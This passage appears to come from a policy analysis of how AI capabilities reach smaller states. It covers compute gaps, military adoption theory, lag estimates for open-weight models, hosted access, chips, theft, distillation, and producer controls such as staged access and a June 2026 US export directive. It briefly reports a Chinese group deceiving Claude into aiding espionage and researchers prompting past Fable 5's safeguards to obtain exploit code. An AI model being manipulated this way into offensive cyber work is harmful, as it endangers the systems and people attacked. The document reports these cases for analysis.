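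The gap in compute does limit what South Korea can do at any given moment. Estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, closing a fiftyfold gap takes five or six halvings, so almost four years later SK Telecom could match the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with the compute it budgeted for A.X K1.

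The gap may hardly matter for narrower jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Another Korean contestant, Upstage, trained Solar Open 2 with 15 billion active parameters on about 10 trillion tokens, which works out to less than half of A.X K1's compute. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model essentially matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than six times its size, on Korean office work. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 on the office-work test, up from its predecessor's 3.4. Upstage built the model for this kind of work, so the jump is better evidence for targeted training than for general ability.

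A.X K1 is not much of a security risk, because anyone planning an attack could have downloaded DeepSeek-V3.1 or GLM-4.6 for free, and these are at least as good at most of the relevant tasks. A domestic model gives a state independence and a fallback if open models stop being available. It increases the state's ability to do harm only if it is better than the models the state could already get.

The South Korean government seems to have concluded that independence at this level isn't enough. The contest originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials now acknowledge that rapid progress elsewhere has changed the competition, particularly since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. The government will keep the contest and start a separate frontier programme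 in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so a programme meant to make Korea more independent will spend more than four-fifths of its budget on American-designed hardware.

### Why access may matter less than the ability to use it

In the same contest, the government eliminated Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, although it ranked tenth in the world on a widely used index of model performance, the highest place for any model from outside the United States and China. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that it was eliminated because it did less well on usability. Motif ranked first of four on benchmarks and last with both experts and users, according to ministry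 scores reported in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). The totals were close, 65.8 points out of 100 for Motif and 70.6 for the winner, SK Telecom, so the weighting may well have decided the outcome.

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) sets out a more developed version of this idea, called adoption-capacity theory. It holds that once states know about a military innovation, its spread depends mostly on how much money it takes to adopt (financial intensity) and how far an armed force must be able to change its recruiting, training and operations (organisational capital). States that fall short may ally with one that has the innovation or look for a cheaper way to counter it.

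The cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* combine the two in different ways:

- Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to learn a new way of fighting. Few countries adopted carrier warfare, and most preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles.
- Nuclear weapons are expensive but need less reorganisation, so money was the main barrier. That barrier has fallen as more scientists have learned how to build them.
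- Suicide bombing costs little but is hard for an established group to take up. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did, while al-Qaeda did.

AI's place in this scheme depends on how it is used. A foreign ministry that translates intercepted messages with a hosted model needs little money and almost no reorganisation. Running the largest open models takes dozens of linked chips and some engineers. An army that lets AI propose targets along a whole front has to change who makes decisions, what officers learn and how units share information. The theory therefore implies that smaller states have good prospects of managing the first two and poor prospects of managing the third. Claim 3 could be true for an attack that a small specialist unit can carry out but false for one that needs the whole army.

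Old institutions can also be a handicap. When Britain built the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, Germany narrowed Britain's naval lead partly because it had no large old fleet to replace. A small state with few established procedures might likewise adopt AI faster than a great power.

The theory's best-known critics are Andrea and Mauro Gilli. Horowitz had found in data on 233 terrorist groups that newer groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, and inferred that older ones were too rigid to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, objected that he had treated every group that didn't adopt the tactic as unable to, though some may not have wanted to. When they added a measure of how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, as a proxy for the incentive to use suicide attacks, the age effect lost statistical significance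 in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that armour was a poor proxy, since most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations.

A state may have no AI weapons because it can't get them, doesn't need them or doesn't want them. *Escalation by Algorithm, Restraint by Architecture*, a study based on interviews and official documents, finds that Pakistan deliberately builds restraint into its military AI. If that is right, a researcher who mistook this restraint for inability would underestimate what Pakistan could do if its policy changed.

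Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation limits the spread of some weapons, but they add complexity as a further obstacle. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's within a few years. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they argue that China has found it much harder to match American stealth fighters, even with cyber espionage. They explained in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks* that a tiny imperfection in a modern aircraft can make the whole system fail. Finding such flaws takes years of testing, and stealing the plans doesn't provide that experience.

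This argument is weak for AI models themselves, because a copy of a model's weights performs exactly like the original, however complex the training was and however little the new owner understands it. The argument is much stronger for the systems a model has to control, such as missiles, radar networks or aircraft.

It has also been wrong about simpler weapons. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), by the same two scholars, examined three kinds of combat drone and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. It concluded that fears about their spread were significantly exaggerated. One of the three was the loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Russia has since used thousands of these weapons despite sanctions, so cheap designs are evidently much easier to produce and adopt.

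The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar case about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, more by spreading it through many industries than by inventing it first. Spreading it depends more on a large pool of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories. Wired-GOV's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that, for countries such as Britain and Canada, a model close to the best available is good enough for most uses, though some military tasks may need the very best. But economic diffusion takes decades, and a government could misuse AI long before most of its industries had adopted it.

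Bayer is more optimistic about small states. In the past, a few great powers developed military technology and passed it on to their allies. Bayer argues that because commercial companies now lead in AI, small states and middle powers have an opportunity of their own. That may be true, but buying the technology was rarely the hardest part of the problem Horowitz describes.

Recent studies of armed forces mostly find that institutions are the main obstacle to adopting AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a 2026 paper by a former US Army aviation officer, draws on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers, industry and academics. The Carnegie Endowment version first recommends recruiting technically skilled people, for fighting units as well as headquarters. The US military has access to the best models, so if it is short of such people, better access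 won't solve the problem for a poorer military.

Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reaches a similar view of the United States by comparing it with Russia, China and Ukraine. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. In Ukraine, charities pay for urgent equipment within days, a government-backed programme called Brave1 gets commercial technology into combat within weeks, and developers working close to the troops update software under fire. Ruzic doubts that other countries could copy the whole system in peacetime, because people tolerate the loose rules and personal risks only when their state's survival is in danger.

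Ruzic compares only a few cases, so it is hard to separate the effect of institutions from that of the war itself. If the explanation is right, though, a poor state fighting for survival may put AI to use faster than a rich one at peace. A smaller state planning a surprise attack would not be under that pressure.

### Whether AI could replace the missing staff

All these arguments assume that a state needs skilled people before it can use AI well, but AI might supply the skill instead. A model that writes software, diagnoses its own errors and explains unfamiliar equipment could do some of the work a ministry now needs engineers for. Money would then matter more than organisation, as it did with nuclear weapons, and claim 3 would become true of many more states.

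Test scores like those of Solar Open 2 show that a model can complete office tasks that someone has chosen, described and prepared. A government without experts may not know which task to set or whether the answer is any good, so the scores don't show whether it could use the model well.

A more informative experiment would give the same whole project to experienced and inexperienced teams, with and without AI. Suppose that, without AI, the experienced teams succeeded 80% of the time and the inexperienced ones 10%. If AI raised these rates to 90% and 80%, it would be replacing skill. If it raised them to 95% and 20%, it would mostly be helping teams that were already skilled, and the gap between strong and weak states would grow. The project would have to last weeks and go wrong in realistic ways, since a short exercise leaves out the parts that need judgement. Nobody seems to have published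 such a test in a ministry or an armed force.

Evidence that AI replaces skilled staff could also come from states' actual operations. If it does, some states with few specialists should start repeatedly running operations that used to take large trained teams. A single success would prove little, because even a weak team is sometimes lucky. An investigator would also have to rule out other explanations, such as hired contractors or help from an ally.

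Some organisational problems would remain in any case. An AI system can draft a procurement contract, but an official has to sign it, and a commander has to trust its advice enough to act on it. In Ruzic's account, Ukraine's advantage comes largely from who is allowed to buy, test and change equipment, and having a model doesn't give anyone that permission.

A state that replaced its engineers with AI would be more vulnerable to losing access to it. If the model were hosted abroad, the supplier could cut off the tool and the expertise at the same time. A downloaded model would be safer, as long as someone in the country still knew how to keep it running.

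## How AI made in the producer states reaches other countries

Few smaller states train better models than they could download, so most of the AI they use comes from American or Chinese developers. Claim 2, that producers control the channels, holds much better for some routes than for others, depending on what a producer can still see and stop after the recipient has obtained the AI.

| Route | What the recipient must supply | What the producer can observe | What it can stop after delivery |
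|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An account, money, an internet connection | Requests and answers, but not always who is really asking | All further use |
| Open weights | Chips, power, engineers | At most the download | Only the release of later models |
| Purchased chips | A data centre, power, engineers, a model | The first buyer | Repairs, software updates, new orders |
| Rented computing | Money, engineers, a model | The customer and the amount of computing used | All further use |
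| AI inside weapons or software | Operators and maintenance crews | Little, if the product works offline | Updates, spare parts, functions that need a connection |
| Stolen weights | Hackers or an insider, then the same hardware as for open weights | Perhaps the theft, but not the use | Only access to later models |
| Distillation | Answers from a teacher, a student model, chips | Requests to a hosted teacher | Further requests, but not use of the answers already collected |

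### Hosted access

Hosted access requires the least from the recipient, and it is cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens a user sends to its Kimi K3 model and $15 per million the model returns, about half the price of some American competitors, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Prices have also fallen quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier.

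The company running a model can read the requests but may misjudge who sent them and why. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive security testing. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it did so worldwide partly because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans. A smaller state's hackers could presumably open accounts through a front company abroad. Producers therefore have firm control over a hosted model but much weaker control over individual users.

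### How far open-weight models trail

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up most of this control, including the chance to fix safeguards as people find holes in them. Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can block them, but a state that one host refuses can try another or run the model itself.

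What a state gains by this route depends on how good the open models are. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time since a closed model first did equally well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a Claude model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model came out. Measuring on release day therefore gives a relatively short lag.

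Epoch AI avoided this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in 5% of the resampled sets of test scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

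Mozilla used measurements from the research group METR of how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It found a lag of 4.4 months. Among closed models this task length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag can be converted into a difference in ability:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed model could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one could.

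Government testers have mostly found longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI's Barry later estimated the lag for cyberattack skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
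|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | General ability | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
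| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | General ability | 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that this is because developers of open models work harder at improving their scores on public tests. An attacker faces problems that nobody has published in advance, so the longer lags are probably the better guide to how much a downloaded model would help them.

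The estimates also leave out many models that companies keep back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex software exploits by itself, only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was strong at the same work. Barry's slightly longer lag suggests that GLM-5.3 did not fully match Mythos Preview, but even the lead from keeping a model private seems to last months rather than years.

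It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, and if that continued, they would catch up with closed models in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's average lag was longer in 2026, at four months, than from January 2023 to October 2025, when it was three. AISI also warned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the big jump in cyber skills that closed models made in April 2026.

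Raschka's two figures also suggest that one producer state acting alone, such as China, could slow this route but not close it. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the best Chinese one by about three months. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing weights, other states would keep the Chinese models they already had. They would wait perhaps three months longer for each later advance, as long as American companies kept publishing.

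### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. At its release, the model ranked fourth in the world on a widely used index of general ability, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. But it did far worse than the best American models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

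The first obstacle to running it is memory. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, lists K3 in a format that takes 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3's weights takes ten of them. That leaves only about 10 of the 1,410 gigabytes for working memory, where the model stores data about the text it is processing. K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once, and serving many people means storing this data for each of them. Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 linked chips is therefore more realistic for a ministry than ten.

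K3 is a mixture of experts, like South Korea's A.X K1. For each token it uses 16 of 896 specialised blocks, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 104 billion active parameters. Using only some of the blocks greatly reduces calculation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different ones. K3 performs about two operations per active parameter, or some 2 × 10¹¹ per token. SK Telecom planned for each of its H200s to perform 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, and at that speed one chip could in theory process more than 1,800 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower, mainly because of the time it takes to move weights out of memory.

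SK Telecom's 1,536 chips would be enough for 24 of the 64-chip installations of K3, and Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud could run about 60. So governments that have built even one large national cluster can run K3, whether or not they could train a rival to it.

A poorer state can use a weaker model that needs less hardware. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index on which K3 had scored 57.1 at release, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The state can also wait for small models to improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

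### Who uses open models

On OpenRouter, whose customers are not typical, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. In Mozilla's survey of software developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

The survey also asked developers what made open models difficult to use. The most common answers were the cost of computing (27%), concerns about security, privacy or legal compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. The respondents were developers rather than officials or soldiers, but their answers fit the view that the ability to use a model matters more than access to it, since most of the obstacles they named remain after the model has been downloaded.

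Governments pass on models from the producer states by building on them and publishing the results. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile have built national models on Meta's Llama. Chavez counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, of which 43 have published their weights or promised to. The United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, built on the Chinese model Qwen, is also open, so a third country can get a Chinese model's abilities from Abu Dhabi without dealing with China, and perhaps in a version better suited to its needs.

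### Chips and rented computing

A state that buys chips gets no AI model with them, but it can run any model it can obtain. It must also provide power, cooling and engineers, which makes this the most demanding of the legal routes. The seller knows who first buys the chips, but often not where they go next. Epoch AI compared trade records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It considers the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, a range wide enough to leave the location of many chips uncertain.

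Even at the low end, that is over 4,500 times the 64 chips that K3 needs. Controls that leak this much can still hold back a country that wants to train frontier models, because training takes enormous numbers of chips, but they are much less likely to stop a determined state from running one.

Customers who rent computing power use chips in someone else's data centre. They avoid having to build their own, but the owner can end the contract at any time. The owner knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but may not know what the machines are doing, so a customer running its own copy of an open model there is harder to monitor than one sending requests to ChatGPT. Renting gives a government little protection against a cut-off unless it can rent from owners in several countries.

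### AI inside weapons and software

Some buyers get AI as part of a finished product, as when an army buys a drone with target recognition or a police force buys software for searching video. The maker has already chosen, adapted and tested the model, so the buyer needs operators and repair crews more than AI engineers. This weakens the view that ability matters more than access, at least for tasks that a single product can do.

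The seller's control depends on the design. A seller can switch off software that has to contact its servers, but a drone that recognises targets using an onboard chip will keep working. Sellers can also write limits into the software, as Kreps proposed, and these last until someone removes them. Otherwise, the seller's main leverage is its control over updates, which matter a great deal in a war like Ukraine's. If the seller is in a smaller state, such as Turkey, the US and Chinese governments may have no say.

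### Theft and distillation

The remaining routes don't need the developer's consent. A state that steals a closed model's weights gets the model itself, with no lag, and can remove its safeguards as if the model were open. The files are large, so a company that limits or watches its outgoing traffic might notice the theft in progress. If a closed model were the size of K3, copying its 1.4 terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 31 hours. After a successful theft, the company could only keep the thief away from the next model, though the thief would still need the 64 chips to run the stolen one.

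Distillation is slower and less exact, but it can start with an ordinary account. A company that hosts the teacher model may notice the large number of questions and close the accounts, but it can't recover the answers already collected. If the teacher is an open model, as it was for some of the training text for SK Telecom's A.X K2, nobody would notice the questions.

A smaller state can also benefit from distillation done by others. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak results in cyberattack tests support the accusation. That makes some sense, since a model distilled from one that refuses to write exploits would learn little about writing them. But a company with less compute, or one that put less effort into cyber training,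 could get the same results without distillation. If Kratsios is right, a Chinese model that anyone can download got some of its ability from a hosted American one. Closing a smaller state's Anthropic account would then do little to deny that state the ability.

### The two effects of falling cost

Training gets cheaper every year, which helps both the states that are behind and the companies that are ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a simple model, adapting an argument about training data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). A developer invests i dollars in compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations this buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance p that those operations produce:

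p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, with two consequences:

- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys higher performance, so the developers who spend most move ahead again.

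The lead therefore doesn't necessarily shrink as capabilities spread. It may even grow, because the largest developers also raise their spending faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret.

The access effect is what matters for a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. Suppose a model needs a certain level of skill to break into a particular kind of control system. Once an attacker's model reaches that level, the attack works, even if the best model in California has meanwhile become ten times better.

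The numbers for training look alarming at first. Pilz, Heim and Brown put the doubling time for the computing power a dollar buys at about two years, and the estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have better algorithms halving the compute needed every eight months. Together these halve the cost twice a year, so after t years a capability that first cost C dollars costs

C ÷ 4ᵗ

A capability that cost $400 million would cost $100 million after one year, $25 million after two and about $6 million after three. The University of Cape Town's $4.2 million grant would cover it a little later. This assumes the newcomer knows the latest methods and has the data and staff to use them, so the wait would be longer in practice.

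But a state willing to wait three to ten months has recently been able to download a model of that standard, with no training cost. For a smaller state, the access effect therefore comes mostly from developers' decisions to publish weights, and it comes years before the state could have trained the model on a small budget. This counts in favour of claim 4, although these decisions can't be reversed and developers in both producer states are making them.

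The performance effect matters more when attackers and defenders compete directly. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that the leaders could use their better models to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Software repairs raise the level of skill an attacker needs, so the threshold isn't fixed for a bank that updates its software every week, but it is for a water plant with twenty-year-old controllers that nobody updates.

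## How producers limit or withdraw access

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives a general account of this kind of power. Global networks, such as those for bank payments or internet traffic, tend to run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funding, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

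Hosted AI models allow a state to monitor foreign users and to cut off their access, and the US government has legal authority over the companies that run them. Chips mainly allow a state to cut off access, and a downloaded model allows neither.

The two effects also depend on each other, since a company can't shut out one country's users unless it knows which users they are.

### Company rules and staged access

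Companies restrict access to their models even without government orders. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their models, and both have left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, wherever it operates. An ownership rule is harder to evade than a location rule, because users can disguise their location with cheap software, but it still depends on customers being honest about their owners.

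Other rules depend on what users ask for. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with "classifiers", smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a harmful cybersecurity task. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set these to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still find little of use. Anthropic also keeps data from customers' use of Fable for 30 days to find and study misuse. These rules are the same in every country, so a hacker in Tehran with a Canadian account faces the same limits as a Canadian.

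Anthropic uses staged access for its most capable model, giving it to chosen users first and to others later or never. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began in early April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business among the launch partners. The partners received Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Mythos found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

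On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the test for admission as whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few organisations in small countries could meet that standard, though these countries benefit when a foreign supplier repairs software they use.

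Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* relays a Financial Times list of the countries where the new partners are based: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include Ukraine, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Estonia or Ghana. Having a partner in a country doesn't mean that the country's government has the model. SK Telecom, for example, was one of the South Korean partners, and nothing suggests that it could pass Mythos on to a ministry.

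Most of the public bodies reported to have access were not national governments. Anthropic told the European Commission on the last weekend of May that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, could have access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). NATO was also given access. Estonia belongs to both the EU and NATO, so it may benefit indirectly.

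CISA, the American government's own cyberdefence agency, had to wait until about 10 June for full access to Mythos Preview, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Yet the National Security Agency was apparently already using Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping it do so. If so, "defenders first" describes Anthropic's policy towards its corporate partners better than its policy towards the American government.

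### The June 2026 withdrawal

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to let the government test their models for 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, the order also envisaged that the government would see models before any other trusted partner, and that a classified threshold would determine which models were covered.

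A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

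The government and Anthropic disagree about what made this necessary. Rozenshtein, an American law professor, sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. He compared what the technique made possible to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known.

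Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is specific and a rival could easily check it. If the claim is right, the directive denied foreign attackers only what they could get from Moonshot.

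Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the two were still in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that foreigners were probably not the intended target, because export control was the only legal tool immediately available and it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans.

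Two weeks later, the department partly relented. In a letter of 26 June quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Outlook Business' *US Relaxes Export Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Amid Security Safeguards*, and all were American. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so a French engineer at an approved company in Texas could use the model, but a French government agency could not. The letter did not exempt Fable.

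The European Union fared worse. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days. It is unclear which version of Mythos this was. Anthropic said the order did not affect its older models, and CISA was still using Mythos Preview on 17 June, so European partners may have kept the older version and lost only the new one.

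The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Approved American organisations had been without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting, and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic was working with the government to readmit them.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, a share of its compute for testing and research, and its reports on misuse before it publishes them. It is not public whether the government demanded all this. Either way, the government had used what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint, and Anthropic's promises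 would give it more of the access to information that they call a panopticon.

OpenAI experienced a milder version of this. It had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to all customers on 26 June, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The request delayed the launch by almost two weeks, although OpenAI received no published order comparable to Anthropic's.

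### Why the directive was legally new

The Commerce Department normally publishes changes to its export rules and invites comments. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with Mythos's abilities could plausibly interest those services, but it knows of no precedent for turning a rule about particular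 countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner.

The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the weights never leave the company's servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department authority over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

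Rozenshtein separates three things that such an order might cover, and the law is different for each:

- The weights are the easiest to call a technology, but a control on them would barely affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- Dangerous answers, such as working attack code, could count as information necessary for using a controlled item. A control on these would justify better filters, and a complete ban only if the filters don't work.
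- All use of the running model is the broadest reading, and the one that Anthropic's description of the order suggests. It is also the hardest to defend under the department's own earlier opinions.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. The department has since withdrawn the requirement, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

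The rules on models are loose for now. The department stated in a letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that exporters no longer need a licence for the Mythos or Fable models. Pre-release testing under the June order is voluntary. No published export rule seems to stop an American company from selling hosted access to a ministry in Ghana or Estonia.

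The main barrier to the most capable models is therefore company policy. Anthropic updated both models on 1 September, putting Fable 5.1 on general sale and keeping Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic now sells *Claude Fable 5.2* for less than its predecessor. But the government has shown that it can shut off such a model in an evening, and a smaller state has no contract or treaty that would prevent this from happening again.

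### Chips and the three-tier plan

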